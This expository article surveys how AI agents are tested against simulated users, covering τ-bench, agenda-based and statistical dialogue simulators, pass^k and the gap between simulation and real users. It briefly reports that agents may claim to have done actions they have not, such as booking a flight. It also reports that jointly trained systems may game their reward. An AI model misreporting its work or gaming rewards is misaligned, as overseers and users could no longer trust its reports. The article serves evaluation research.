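# Testing AI agents against simulated users and systems

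## The parts of a test with a simulated counterpart

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on other software, such as by looking up an order, editing a file or issuing a refund. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and operate office programs. An agent's next step depends on what the customer replies and what the software returns, so a fixed list of questions with an answer key can't test how well it does this work. Developers therefore often build a second program that takes the place of the customer, the colleague or the software, and run the agent against it, sometimes thousands of times, before any real customer uses it.

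The *agent under test* is the agent whose behaviour the test measures. Its *counterpart* is whatever it interacts with during the test, and a *simulated user* is a counterpart that produces the user's side of the interaction. Researchers were already building simulated users in the 1990s, as artificial callers for telephone dialogue systems.

Most agents now run on a large language model, and so do most of their simulated users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines such a model as one trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks, for example generating or summarising text. The *prompt* is the input that the model processes, and a developer can make the same model act as a shop assistant or an angry customer by changing the prompt. *Fine-tuning* changes the model itself by training it further on additional data, such as records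 of real customers. *Reinforcement learning* trains a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones, so that it produces more of the desirable ones. A *tool call* lets a model that only produces text act on software. The model writes the name of a function and the values to use, and the surrounding program runs that function and adds the result to the model's input.

### One customer-service run

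*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of customer-service tests for agents, includes an example from an online shop. A language model plays the customer, Mei Davis, following a prompt. She wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only one of these things, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The prompt also describes her as in debt, sad and very brief. The agent under test can't see this *user goal* and has to learn it from her in conversation.

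The agent has the shop's written policy and a set of tools for reading and changing the shop's database. In a successful run, it finds the order and checks the policy, which allows only one return or exchange on a delivered order, so Davis cannot have both. The agent calculates that returning the bottle would refund $54.04 and the exchange would save $41.64, tells her this, and asks her to confirm the return. It then sends a tool call, `return_delivered_order_items`, with the order number, the bottle's item number and the credit card for the refund. Ordinary Python code carries out the call and changes the order's status. Davis sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. When she has what she wants, the simulated user sends a stop signal and the run ends.

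The scorer, a short program, then compares the database with the one final state that Yao and colleagues worked out in advance, and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts. The run scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. The conversation can take any course, because its wording doesn't affect the score apart from those two amounts.

Checking the database can catch an agent that reports something it hasn't done. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that an agent may write that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists. But a check on the final state can miss mistakes made along the way. An agent could return the bottle without asking Davis to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy, and still score 1. The check can also fail an agent that finds a better solution than the test expects. On a flight-booking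 problem in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, and the scorer counted the run as a failure.

A run has four parts: an agent, a counterpart with a hidden goal, software whose state changes, and a scorer. The *trajectory* is the full record of the messages, tool calls and results that passed between them. Engineers read trajectories to find out why a run failed and whether the agent or the test was at fault.

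### Why a program plays the customer

A person could read Mei Davis's instructions and type her side of the conversation, but people are expensive and slow. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, a survey covering search engines, recommender systems and conversational assistants, write that smaller companies typically cannot afford the recruitment that large industrial laboratories pay for, and that only a few academic studies of reasonable size include people other than university students. A developer can also compare two versions of an agent on live customers in an A/B test, but Anthropic warns that this takes days or weeks and needs enough traffic. A test with a simulated user can run every time a programmer changes the code.

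People are also hard to reuse. Someone who has used the agent to return an item has learned how it works and will behave differently the next time, so a fair comparison with a later version needs new participants. A simulated user can start every run with no memory of the last one. Its replies still vary, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. The test is repeatable in the sense that every run uses the same instructions and, unless the developer changes it, the same model.

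Simulation is also safer. A bad agent on live traffic can cancel the wrong flight. Even less serious mistakes may leave customers with a poor opinion of the service, a risk Balog and Zhai associate with live trials. When both the customer and the shop are simulated, the agent's mistakes don't affect real bookings.

### The score is an average over users

Balog and Zhai describe a simulated user as a function. Its inputs are the task, the system the user faces, facts about the user such as technical skill or preferences, and the history of the interaction. Its output is the user's next action. The history matters because a customer who leaves the order number out of the first message may well supply it when the agent asks. In the formula below, a "way of behaving" means a whole function of this kind, and a fixed list of lines is the simplest case.

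The score of an agent $a$ can then be written as

$$V(a)=\sum_{g} p(g)\sum_{b} q(b\mid g)\; s(a,g,b)$$

where $g$ is a user goal and $b$ a way of behaving. The term $p(g)$ is the share of conversations in which the user has goal $g$. The term $q(b\mid g)$ is the share of users with that goal who behave in way $b$, and $s(a,g,b)$ is the probability that the agent succeeds with such a user. It is a probability because both sides produce their text partly at random, so the same pairing may succeed on one run and fail on the next.

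During a test, whoever wrote the task list determines $p$, usually by giving each task equal weight, and the simulated user determines $q$. In use, the customers determine both. Replacing people with a program doesn't change the agent or the scorer, but it changes $q$, so $V(a)$ becomes an average over a different population of users. Running more conversations with the same simulated user gives a more precise estimate of that average, which may still differ from the average over real customers.

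A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that all customers want the same thing and differ only in whether they volunteer their order number at the start, and that 90% of simulated users do so compared with 40% of real ones.

| | Success if the user volunteers the number | Success if not | Score in simulation | Score in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 50% | 0.86 | 0.66 |
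| Agent B | 80% | 70% | 0.79 | 0.74 |

Agent A's score in simulation is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. In use it is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. A developer who trusts the simulation picks A, which then fails 34 of every 100 customers, where B would have failed 26. The ranking reverses because A's success rate drops by 40 percentage points without the order number, while B's drops by only 10. If both had dropped by the same amount, the simulation would have overstated both scores but still ranked the agents correctly. The two agents would score equally if two thirds of users volunteered the number.

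If the only problem with the test is its mix of users, the developer can correct the result by measuring success separately for users who open with their order number and users who don't, then weighting the two success rates by each group's share of real customers. She needs to know those shares, and the test must include enough users who don't give the number at first. Those users must also respond as real customers would when the agent asks for it.

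The percentages in the table are made up, but a real experiment used the same design. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran 165 τ-bench tasks with the same agent and the same scorer and changed only the customer. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with 451 recruited people as customers. With most of the general-purpose language models in that role, it succeeded more often, up to 77.8% of the time. The simulated customers often gave a full name, email address, order number and date all at once, while a person would typically ask for help with a return and give a first name. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from this early disclosure, since the simulated customers were also more polite and complained less.

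### Estimating performance and finding faults

Everything so far has assumed that the developer wants to know how well the agent will do in use, or which of two agents will do better. For that purpose, the mix of simulated users has to roughly match the mix of real ones, and rare customers hardly affect the score. A customer who appears in one of a thousand conversations can change it by at most 0.001.

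A developer looking for faults wants to test the agent on the one-in-a-thousand customer. In 165 conversations drawn in realistic proportions, such a customer has about a 15% chance of appearing. A tester built to find faults can play that customer every time. A single failure is useful if an engineer can reproduce it and fix the cause, so the conversations don't need to match realistic proportions. But the failure should still follow from something a real user or attacker could do, because otherwise the engineer is fixing a problem nobody will meet.

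A simulated user may need little realism to find faults. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook tested its social network with a simulated community of bots, called WW. To expose some bugs in the Messenger service, the bots only had to keep sending one another messages, whatever the messages contained. The bugs appeared as a fall in measures such as the number of messages sent. To test defences against scams, Ahlgren and colleagues wanted more realistic bots, some that behaved reasonably like scammers and others that responded to scammers as ordinary users do. Anthropic also uses simulated users to find faults, in long adversarial conversations that stress-test its models.

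Tests with hostile testers and tests with cooperative simulated customers measure different things. If a hostile tester makes an agent fail in 30 runs out of 100, that does not mean the agent would fail with 30% of customers, since most customers are not hostile. Likewise, a 95% success rate with patient, cooperative simulated customers is weak evidence that the agent would hold up against someone trying to trick it.

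### Platform realism and end-user realism

Ahlgren and colleagues introduced two terms. *Platform realism* is the degree to which a simulation uses the real platform, and *end-user realism* is how faithfully the simulated interactions mimic those of real users. Their Messenger bots had high platform realism because the messages they sent each other went through Facebook's own production code, part of a system of several hundred million lines. The bots did not need end-user realism and had very little of it, since no person uses Messenger the way they did.

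Facebook was testing the platform itself, whereas a customer service agent stands between a platform and its users, so a test of the agent can be unrealistic about either. Mei Davis's shop has little platform realism. Yao and colleagues deliberately simplified its databases and rules, and they limited each order to one return or exchange partly to keep the tasks simple. Zhou and colleagues raised end-user realism by having people interact with the agent, but they left the shop as artificial as before. The users were still not fully realistic, because the participants played customers from written instructions and had no parcels of their own to return.

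A company might do the reverse and run its agent on a faithful copy of its own order system, with a crude script playing the customer. This test could expose a tool call that the real system would reject, but it would be a poor guide to how often customers get what they came for.

Testing on a real platform has drawbacks, and even WW was not fully realistic. Its bots skipped the screens that people see and called the company's internal software libraries directly, which is more efficient but cannot reveal faults in the screens. A simulation on real infrastructure can also run only as fast as the infrastructure allows, and bots that act faster than people may trigger timing errors that look like bugs. Because real users share the platform, Facebook's engineers had to keep the bots from contacting them, distorting the company's statistics or using so much computing power that the service suffered.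 A mock shop like the one in τ-bench does not need these precautions.

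## Rule-based and statistical users of dialogue systems

The telephone dialogue systems of the 1990s and 2000s booked flights or recommended restaurants by collecting a few pieces of information from the caller. A component called the *dialogue manager* chose what to say next by following a rule called its *policy*. Engineers usually wrote several policies by hand and tried them on people. Researchers also wanted to learn policies by reinforcement learning, which takes far more conversations than anyone had recorded. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues estimated in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (2007) that a typical collection had around a thousand dialogues and that learning a policy required around ten thousand.

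Recordings show how a caller answered the question the system asked, but not how the same caller would have answered a different one. A system that learns from recordings alone therefore can't try a new strategy, as Schatzmann and others noted in a 2006 survey. A simulated user answers whatever the system asks, as often as necessary. Researchers often used the same simulated user both to train a policy and to score it.

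Most of these simulated users exchanged *dialogue acts* with the system instead of words. A dialogue act represents what an utterance does and what information it carries, so "I want to go to London" becomes `provide_info(dest_city=london)`. The destination city is a *slot*, a field that the system has to fill. Using dialogue acts meant that researchers didn't have to imitate the variety of human speech.

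### The bigram user

Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed the simplest statistical user in 1997. Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2005), describe it as a table of probabilities

$$P(a_u \mid a_s)$$

where $a_s$ is the system's last act and $a_u$ is the user's reply. The name *bigram* refers to this pair of neighbouring acts. A researcher can fill in the table by counting how often each reply follows each system act in recorded conversations, although Eckert and colleagues did not do this themselves.

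Suppose that a flight-booking system asks such a user for the departure city, and the program draws "Boston" from the table. The system then asks for the destination, and the program may well draw "Boston" again, since nothing in the table rules it out. The system hasn't recognised the answers reliably, so it asks for the departure city again, and this time the program draws "London". When the system asks whether London is correct, the user confirms it, because yes is the most common reply to that type of question. Each reply fits the question before it, but together the replies don't match those of a traveller with a particular trip in mind.

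Balog and Zhai list the task and the history among the inputs to a simulated user. The bigram user has no task, and its history is only one act long. A longer history would help, but the number of possible sequences grows so quickly with length that recorded dialogues rarely contain enough examples of each.

Levin and colleagues later estimated, for each slot the system might request, how likely the user was to supply it and how many other slots the user would volunteer. This made the replies more orderly, but the simulated user still had no goal. Scheffler and Young gave the user a fixed goal and mapped out in advance every path a conversation could take, so their simulated user worked for only one task. Pietquin made the probabilities depend on the goal and added a count of how often the user had already given each piece of information, so that a caller who had to repeat himself became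 more likely to hang up. He chose these probabilities by common sense and did not test them on real conversations. In *Learning user simulations for information state update dialogue systems*, Georgila, Henderson and Lemon (2005) instead trained a model to choose the user's act from features of the current state of the dialogue.

### The agenda-based user

The simulated user that Schatzmann and colleagues introduced in 2007 tracks what it still has to say. Its goal consists of *constraints*, which describe the place the user wants, and *requests* for facts about that place. Its *agenda* is a stack of dialogue acts, which the program adds to and removes from only at the top. At the start, the program draws a random goal from the system's database. It turns each constraint into an `inform` act and each request into a `request` act, and puts `bye()` at the bottom of the stack.

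After each system turn, the program updates the goal. It fills in any requested fact that the system has supplied, and it may add a constraint if the system has asked about something the goal doesn't mention. It then *pushes* new acts onto the stack in response to the system, and deletes duplicates and requests that already have an answer. Finally, it *pops* one or more acts off the top to form the user's turn.

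In the 2007 paper's example, the user wants the name, address and phone number of a centrally located bar that serves beer. The middle column shows the stack after the pushes and deletions, with the top item first. The acts in the last column then leave the stack.

| System's turn | Agenda, top item first | Acts popped to form the user's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Greets the user and offers help | `inform`: a bar; `inform`: serves beer; `inform`: in the centre; `request`: its name; `request`: its address; `request`: its phone number; `bye()` | Two: asks for a bar serving beer |
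| Takes this as a wine bar and asks for the price range | `negate`: no, beer; `inform`: cheap; `inform`: in the centre; the same three requests; `bye()` | One: insists on beer |
| Asks whether a bar serving beer is correct | `affirm`: yes; `inform`: cheap; `inform`: in the centre; the same three requests; `bye()` | Three: says yes, and asks for somewhere cheap in the centre |
| Recommends Murphy's on Main Square | `request`: its phone number; `bye()` | One: asks for the phone number |
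| Gives the number | `bye()` | One: says goodbye |

The system's second turn mentions a wine bar and asks about price. The wine bar conflicts with the constraint on drinks, so the program pushes a denial onto the stack. For the question about price, it adds "cheap" to the goal and pushes an answer. The denial is on top, so the answer about price stays on the stack until the user's third turn. A bigram user would have lost the answer by then, because the system's next question was about beer. When the system recommends Murphy's on Main Square, it supplies the name and the address, so the program deletes its requests for them.

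Chance enters at two points. The program draws the number of acts to pop, usually a small one, and this number determines how much the user volunteers. It also draws what to push. If the system's turn has $M$ items, the probability of pushing the acts $u_1,\dots,u_M$ is

$$P(u_1,\dots,u_M \mid a_m, G)=\prod_{i=1}^{M} P(u_i \mid a_m[i], G)$$

where $a_m[i]$ is the $i$-th item in the system's turn and $G$ is the updated goal. Without this simplification, a designer would need a probability for every possible change from one stack to another, far too many to set by hand or to estimate from recordings. With it, she only has to decide how a user with a given goal reacts to a single item. A user who hears "wine" but wants beer might simply say no, for example, or might repeat the word "beer".

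Schatzmann and colleagues set all these probabilities by hand and used the resulting simulated user to train a dialogue manager for tourist information. In a typical training run, the manager's performance levelled off after about 25,000 simulated conversations. Forty people then tried the system, which recommended a suitable place in 145 of 160 conversations even though the speech recogniser got about 30% of the words wrong. A policy learned from a hand-built simulated user can therefore work with real people. However, the trial did not compare the system with another or test whether scores with the simulated user predict scores with people.

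The agenda stores what the user still has to say, but the program can choose the pushes and pops in different ways. Balog and Zhai give rule-based, probabilistic and machine-learned models as alternatives for a simulated user, and researchers have built agenda-based users of all three kinds. Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, describe agenda-based users as built on hand-crafted rules, which is true of their own version but not of all of them. Schatzmann and Young (2009), in *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model*, built a probabilistic version and estimated its probabilities from 160 recorded conversations. Because a recording contains the caller's words but not the caller's agenda, their algorithm finds the sequences of stacks that could have produced those words and adjusts the probabilities to make the recorded conversations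 more likely. To keep the number of probabilities manageable, they grouped the situations a user can face into about 30 types, and the possible pushes into another 30. They did this grouping by hand, and also wrote the rules for updating the goal by hand.

### Testing a system on a different simulated user

A policy can score well because it suits the peculiarities of the simulated user it was trained with. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues tested policies on other simulated users to look for this effect in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005). They fitted the bigram, Levin and Pietquin users to 697 recorded conversations between 97 people and four travel-booking systems, then trained one policy with each user over 100,000 simulated conversations. Each policy had to find out and confirm the departure city, destination, date and time of a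 flight. In the test, a conversation earned 25 points for each slot filled and 25 more for each slot confirmed, and lost a point for every system action.

The policy trained with the bigram user scored 129.9 with that same user. The best of the four hand-written systems had scored 108.2, but with real callers, so the two scores come from different users as well as different systems. The bigram policy's score fell to 62.9 with Pietquin's user. The policies trained with the Levin and Pietquin users scored about the same as the bigram policy when tested with the bigram user, so a developer who tested only with that user could not have told the weak policy from the better ones.

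The bigram policy failed because it often confirmed information by repeating it without asking a question. A system can confirm a city implicitly by repeating it in the next question, as in "And on what date do you want to go to New York?" Some callers in the recordings replied to turns containing an implicit confirmation, so the bigram user replied even when the policy asked nothing. The table could not represent that a caller may say nothing when there is no question. Pietquin's user often stayed silent, and the system lost points for each wasted turn.

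All three policies also asked for too much at once, a fault that this test could not reveal. They opened by asking for all four slots, and on average they asked for more than 90% of the missing slots at each point in the conversation, compared with 24% to 43% for the hand-written systems. Schatzmann and colleagues expected real callers to respond to so many questions with answers that the recogniser would misunderstand, or to hang up, but none of the three simulated users did either. Testing on a second simulated user exposes a weakness only if that user reacts to it differently from the one used in training.

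To check the learned policies without a simulated user, they tested whether 643 of the recorded conversations had gone better when the system acted more like a learned policy. The correlation was 0.28 for the policy trained with Pietquin's user and 0.16 for the bigram policy. Both are weak, and the second could be due to chance. The recordings also provide no evidence about opening with four questions, because none of the recorded systems did that.

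### Simulated recognition errors and a trial with people

When a simulated user passes its acts directly to the system, there are no recognition errors. Schatzmann and colleagues introduced these errors in their 2005 experiment by fitting the simulated users to the speech recogniser's output instead of to what the callers had said. The alternative is a separate error model that alters some of the user's acts before they reach the system, for example by changing "beer" to "wine". The designer can then raise or lower the error rate without changing the simulated user.

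Schatzmann and Young used an error model of this kind and then checked the results with people. They trained policies with two agenda-based users, one that followed hand-written rules and one that used probabilities estimated from recordings. Thirty-six people then held two conversations with each of three systems. One system used a policy trained with the hand-written user. The other two used policies trained with the estimated user, one with simulated errors in 25% of the user's turns and one without. A successful conversation scored 100 points, minus one for each turn.

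Without simulated errors, the policy trained with the estimated user scored 83.15 with people, and the one trained with the hand-written user scored 72.21. Tests with simulated users had ranked the two policies correctly but predicted the scores poorly. When the recogniser made few mistakes, conversations with people averaged about 80 points across the three systems, compared with about 95 for conversations with the hand-written user and less than 60 for those with the estimated user.

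The estimated user was therefore a less accurate predictor, but it trained the better policy. Schatzmann and Young relate this to a debate about whether a simulated user should copy real users as closely as possible. A simulated user can help in training by putting the system in unfamiliar situations, even if it behaves differently from the average caller. For testing, it should above all rank policies correctly.

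Training policies with simulated errors helped in simulation but not with people. On the hand-written simulated user, policies trained with errors beat those trained without by more than ten points when the error rate was high. With people, the policy trained with errors did worse on most measures than the same kind of policy trained without them. The simulated error rate was realistic, since the recogniser misunderstood 28.3% of people's turns. But people coped with the errors much better than the simulation had implied, and their average scores fell only slightly as errors increased.

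### Neural simulated users

Writing an agenda-based user takes expert work even for a simple task, because the designer has to anticipate many unusual cases. For a task such as negotiation, it may be impractical to write rules at all. In 2016, El Asri, He and Suleman trained a *sequence-to-sequence* model to play the user in restaurant search. Such a model is a neural network that reads one sequence, here the conversation so far, and produces another, here the user's next move. In 2018, Kreyssig and colleagues trained a network that wrote the user's sentences directly, without choosing a dialogue act first. Neither needed a hand-built stack, but a network without one has no guarantee of sticking to its goal. (Training methods have changed a great deal since, and a later section covers trained users based on large language models.)

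Shi and colleagues compared rule-based and statistical users in restaurant search and booking, using 1,310 conversations from a public collection called MultiWOZ. They built six simulated users. Three chose their acts with an agenda. One of these worded them with hand-written templates, one with sentences retrieved from the conversations, and one with sentences generated by a network. The other three chose their acts with a network trained on the conversations. One of these used templates, one used retrieved sentences, and one used a single network for everything from reading the system's message to writing the reply. Ten volunteers read sample conversations and scored the users on keeping to their goals. The single-network user scored 3.18, and the other five scored between 4.58 and 4.98.

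Shi and colleagues trained one system with each simulated user, then ran every system with every user for 200 conversations. They also had 100 crowd workers try each system and report whether it had solved their problem. A partial solution counted as half a success.

| User that trained the system | Success with that user | Average success with all six users | Problems solved, according to people |
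|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 97.5% | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| Agenda, retrieved sentences | 90.0% | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| Agenda, generated sentences | 95.0% | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| Trained network, templates | 99.0% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Trained network, retrieved sentences | 93.5% | 57.3% | 82.3% |
| Trained network, end to end | 77.0% | 46.1% | 60.7% |

The system that scored highest with the simulated user it was trained on, at 99%, ranked fifth with people. With the three agenda-based users, it succeeded in only 23% to 36% of conversations. Shi and colleagues attributed this to the simulated users that were trained networks, which mostly followed the common paths in the recordings and seldom asked whether anything else was available. The agenda-based users had an explicit rule for asking this, so the systems trained with them had practised answering.

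When results were averaged over all six simulated users, the same two systems came out on top as with the crowd workers, and the same system came last. The average is more reliable than a single simulated user. For instance, people clearly preferred the system trained with the agenda and generated sentences to the one trained with the template network, but with the network with retrieved sentences as the simulated user, it scored slightly lower, 96.5% to 97.5%. Still, the averages are not estimates of success with people. The system trained with the network and retrieved sentences averaged 57.3% with simulated users and 82.3% with people. The order in the middle of the table is also uncertain, because there were only six systems and the human results have margins of error of about five to seven percentage points.

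The volunteers' opinions of the simulated users did not identify the best trainer either. They rated the template network highest overall, at 4.74, but the agenda-based user with retrieved sentences, rated only 3.74, trained the system that did best with people. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the variety of wording that system was trained on.

### Other problems known by 2020

Simulated users were less varied than people. In 2005, Schatzmann and colleagues found that simple statistics could distinguish simulated conversations from real ones, and that no available method reproduced the range of human behaviour. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, some crowd workers gave every detail in one message, others gave details only when they had to, and a few ignored their instructions and asked about restaurants outside their task.

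The simulated user that Schatzmann and Young built in 2009 also could not relax a constraint during a conversation, although it could add one. It therefore could not behave like a caller who learns that no cheap hotel is available and agrees to pay more. The trials with people did not test this either, because every task given to the participants in 2007 and 2009 had a matching place in the database.

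Some researchers trained the simulated user and the dialogue system together, each learning from the other, so that they would not have to build a good user first. Shi and colleagues warned that the two can learn to collect the reward in ways that would not help a person. They also pointed out that published success rates were hard to compare because each research group tested on its own simulated user, and a more demanding user could lower a system's score. Groups often described their simulated users in too little detail for others to rebuild them. Shi and colleagues released the code for all six of their simulated users so that other groups could test on them too.

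## Language models prompted to play the user

The designer of an agenda-based user had to write rules for how a caller would react to each kind of question. A language model can hold a conversation without such rules, so the designer can describe the caller in ordinary English and the model writes the replies. τ-bench, which *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes as well known and widely adopted, works this way. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench in June 2024 with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. It released τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026.

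### What the user model reads and writes

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) prints the full prompt for its simulated customer. The first part, which is the same for every task, tells the model to play a customer contacting a service representative, to write one message at a time, and to paraphrase its instructions instead of copying them. The customer should wait for the agent to ask before giving information, and should treat anything the instructions leave out as unknown. The second part describes one customer under fixed headings: the reason for the call, what the customer knows and doesn't know, and what to do as the conversation develops.

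One of these customers, Sophia Silva, wants to fly from Chicago to Philadelphia on 26 May. She wants the same flight she took on 10 May, but she doesn't know its number. She would like to bring a second passenger, Kevin Smith, and book an aisle seat and a middle seat together. If the total is more than $500, she will book only for herself. She doesn't want insurance and will pay only with one of the certificates in her account.

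Few real customers decide so much in advance. Silva's instructions are this detailed because the scorer accepts only one final state of the database. If they didn't specify whether she wanted insurance, one agent might sell her a policy and another might not. Both could have served her well, but their bookings would differ, so one would fail.

At each turn, the model reads its prompt and the conversation so far, then writes the customer's next message. It doesn't see the agent's tool calls or the company's policy. It also has no stack of things left to say, so it must infer from the transcript which requests it has already made. To end the conversation, it writes one of three markers that the surrounding program looks for. One means the customer has what she wanted, and another means the agent has passed her to someone else. The third means the instructions don't cover the situation, so the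 model can end the conversation instead of making something up.

### Why one conversation proves little

Actions that write to the database, such as refunds and cancellations, affect an agent's success much more than lookups do. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' runs with correct ones. When Claude Sonnet 4 worked on the airline tasks, each extra or missing write cut its odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for each extra or missing lookup. Part of this gap follows from the scoring rule, because an extra lookup doesn't change the database that the scorer checks.

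Barres and colleagues set the agent and the simulated customer to the lowest level of randomness, but the results still varied between four runs of the same task. Running each task once gives only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate, even over a whole set of tasks. For example, an agent that passes 28 of the 50 airline tasks scores 56%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

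Yao and colleagues also wanted to know whether an agent that succeeds once will keep succeeding, since a company receives the same request from many customers. They introduced *pass^k*, the probability that $k$ independent attempts at the same task all succeed. If the agent attempts each of $T$ tasks $n$ times and succeeds $c_i$ times on task $i$, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

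The denominator counts the ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$, and the numerator counts the choices in which every run succeeded. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs of a task. For $k=1$, the estimate is 6/8 = 0.75. For $k=4$, there are 70 ways to choose four runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 15/70 ≈ 0.21.

A simpler method would raise 0.75 to the fourth power, which gives 0.32, but its estimates are too high on average. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 75%, its true chance of four successes in a row is 0.32. Over many repetitions of the eight-run experiment, the formula above averages 0.32, while the simpler method averages 0.39, because a lucky set of eight runs raises the fourth power by more than an unlucky set lowers it.

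Two agents can both score 75% at $k=1$ and differ greatly at $k=4$. An agent that always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 0.75 at every $k$. Another that solves each task three times out of four scores 0.32. The first is easier to put to work, because the company can learn which requests to send to its staff. (Coding tests often report a different measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. The two are equal when $k=1$.)

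### Customers with tools of their own

The simulated customers Mei Davis and Sophia Silva can only talk. A customer who calls technical support also has to restart a phone or change a setting, for example, which the agent can't do for her. τ²-bench added a telecom company whose simulated customers have a mock phone, with 15 functions for reading its state and 15 for changing it.

One customer, John Smith, reports that his phone shows no service. Before the conversation starts, the program has switched on airplane mode and dislodged the SIM card. The agent asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he sees any signal bars. The model playing Smith calls `get_network_status()` and reports that airplane mode is on and there is no signal. He switches airplane mode off when the agent tells him to, but the signal doesn't return. The agent then has him check the SIM card and put it back in, and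 the phone shows full signal. The scorer checks only that the phone has service.

Ordinary code in the mock phone determines what Smith sees after each instruction from the agent. Without the mock phone, the prompt's author would have to anticipate the result of every instruction the agent might give, or let the model invent it. The prompt also tells the customer to use a tool only when the agent asks, and to take one action at a time. Without these rules, a capable model playing the customer might repair the phone by itself.

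The same design lets a program generate the tasks. For each fault, Barres and colleagues supplied a function that causes it, the actions that repair it and a check that the repair worked. They combined faults from 15 groups into 2,285 tasks and kept 114 for the test. The program confirmed that each task was solvable and stayed unsolved until the last repair.

GPT-4.1 succeeded on 74% of the retail tasks, 56% of the airline tasks and 34% of the telecom tasks. To find out how much of the difficulty came from working through a customer, Barres and colleagues removed the customer and gave the agent the customer's tools as well as its own, along with a written summary of the problem. GPT-4.1 scored 18 percentage points lower with the customer than without, and o4-mini scored 25 points lower. Some of that drop may be due to the simulated customer's own mistakes.

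The customer's personality also affected how well agents did. Some prompts described a patient 41-year-old office administrator, and others a 64-year-old retired librarian who panics at technical terms and worries about losing her photos. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. When the prompt gave no personality at all, which developers might easily assume is a neutral choice, agents did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

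### Company documents and telephone calls

In the first two versions, the agent's instructions contain all the rules it needs. *τ³-Bench* (Sierra, 2026) added a simulated bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents, and some of the tools appear only in those documents. GPT-5.2 solved about 25% of the 97 simulated customer tasks at release, and 40% when given exactly the documents it needed. In a later post that discusses Claude Opus 4.7, Sierra put the room for improvement at about 63 points, which implies a best score of around 37%.

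The other addition was a simulated caller who speaks. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned the customer's side of 278 tasks from the shop, the airline and the telecom company into audio. The test is *full-duplex*, so both sides can speak and listen at the same time. Callers have various accents and may be phoning from a noisy café over a bad connection. Every two seconds, a language model decides whether the caller should interrupt, give way or murmur something like "uh-huh". The simulation doesn't run in real time, so *τ-Voice* can use a large, slow model for the caller.

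GPT-5 solved 85% of these tasks in text. Voice agents solved 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% with accents, noise and interruptions. Many calls failed near the start, when the agent misheard one letter of a name or confirmation code and couldn't identify the customer. According to Sierra's *τ-voice*, a post from May 2026, the best voice agent improved from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, while the best text agents scored about 85%.

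Other groups have kept the scoring and made the callers more demanding. *DuplexWorld* (2026) applies the database check and pass^k to voice agents in six settings. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), callers change their priorities, withdraw a request or add another while the agent is still working, and interrupt it when it reads out the result. τ-bench's original customers may have several requests, but they don't normally change their minds during the conversation.

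### Other ways to use a simulated user

ToolSandbox, which Apple researchers published in 2024, also has a language model play the user, but it checks the agent's progress during the run. According to a comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), it has 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools, and it scores intermediate and final milestones as well as events that must not happen. Such a check could catch an agent that returned Mei Davis's water bottle before asking her to confirm. However, someone has to specify the milestones for each scenario, and an agent that takes a sensible route nobody foresaw may miss one.

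The simulated travellers in UserBench, a travel-planning test from 2025, start with a vague request and reveal their preferences gradually and often indirectly. The agent has to interpret hints as well as ask questions, whereas it can learn Silva's wishes by asking because her prompt lists them precisely. *When Interfaces Speak* replaces most of the conversation with a form or screen. The agent writes the code for it, the simulated user fills it in, and the scorer checks the database as τ-bench does.

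In workplace tests, the simulated person may be a colleague instead of a customer. TheAgentCompany, published in 2024, gives the agent office tasks at a mock software firm, where it can message colleagues played by language models. A customer starts the conversation and decides when it ends, but with colleagues the agent has to realise that it should ask, and whom. Each colleague may have only one fact that the agent needs.

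### Mistakes by the simulated customer

Prompted models don't always follow their instructions. Barres and colleagues took a sample of conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent, and had two reviewers read each one. The reviewers looked for errors by the customer and judged whether each error made the task impossible to complete.

| Company | Conversations | Customer errors | Errors that made the task impossible |
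|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47 | 13 |
| Retail | 50 | 20 | 6 |
| Telecom | 50 | 8 | 3 |

In 30 of the 67 errors in the airline and retail conversations, the simulated customer broke a rule about the form of the conversation, which usually did no harm. In another 17, the customer invented or misstated a fact, such as a payment method, and the agent could generally recover. Most of the serious errors were among the 15 in which the customer left out part of the goal and the 5 in which the customer ended the conversation too soon.

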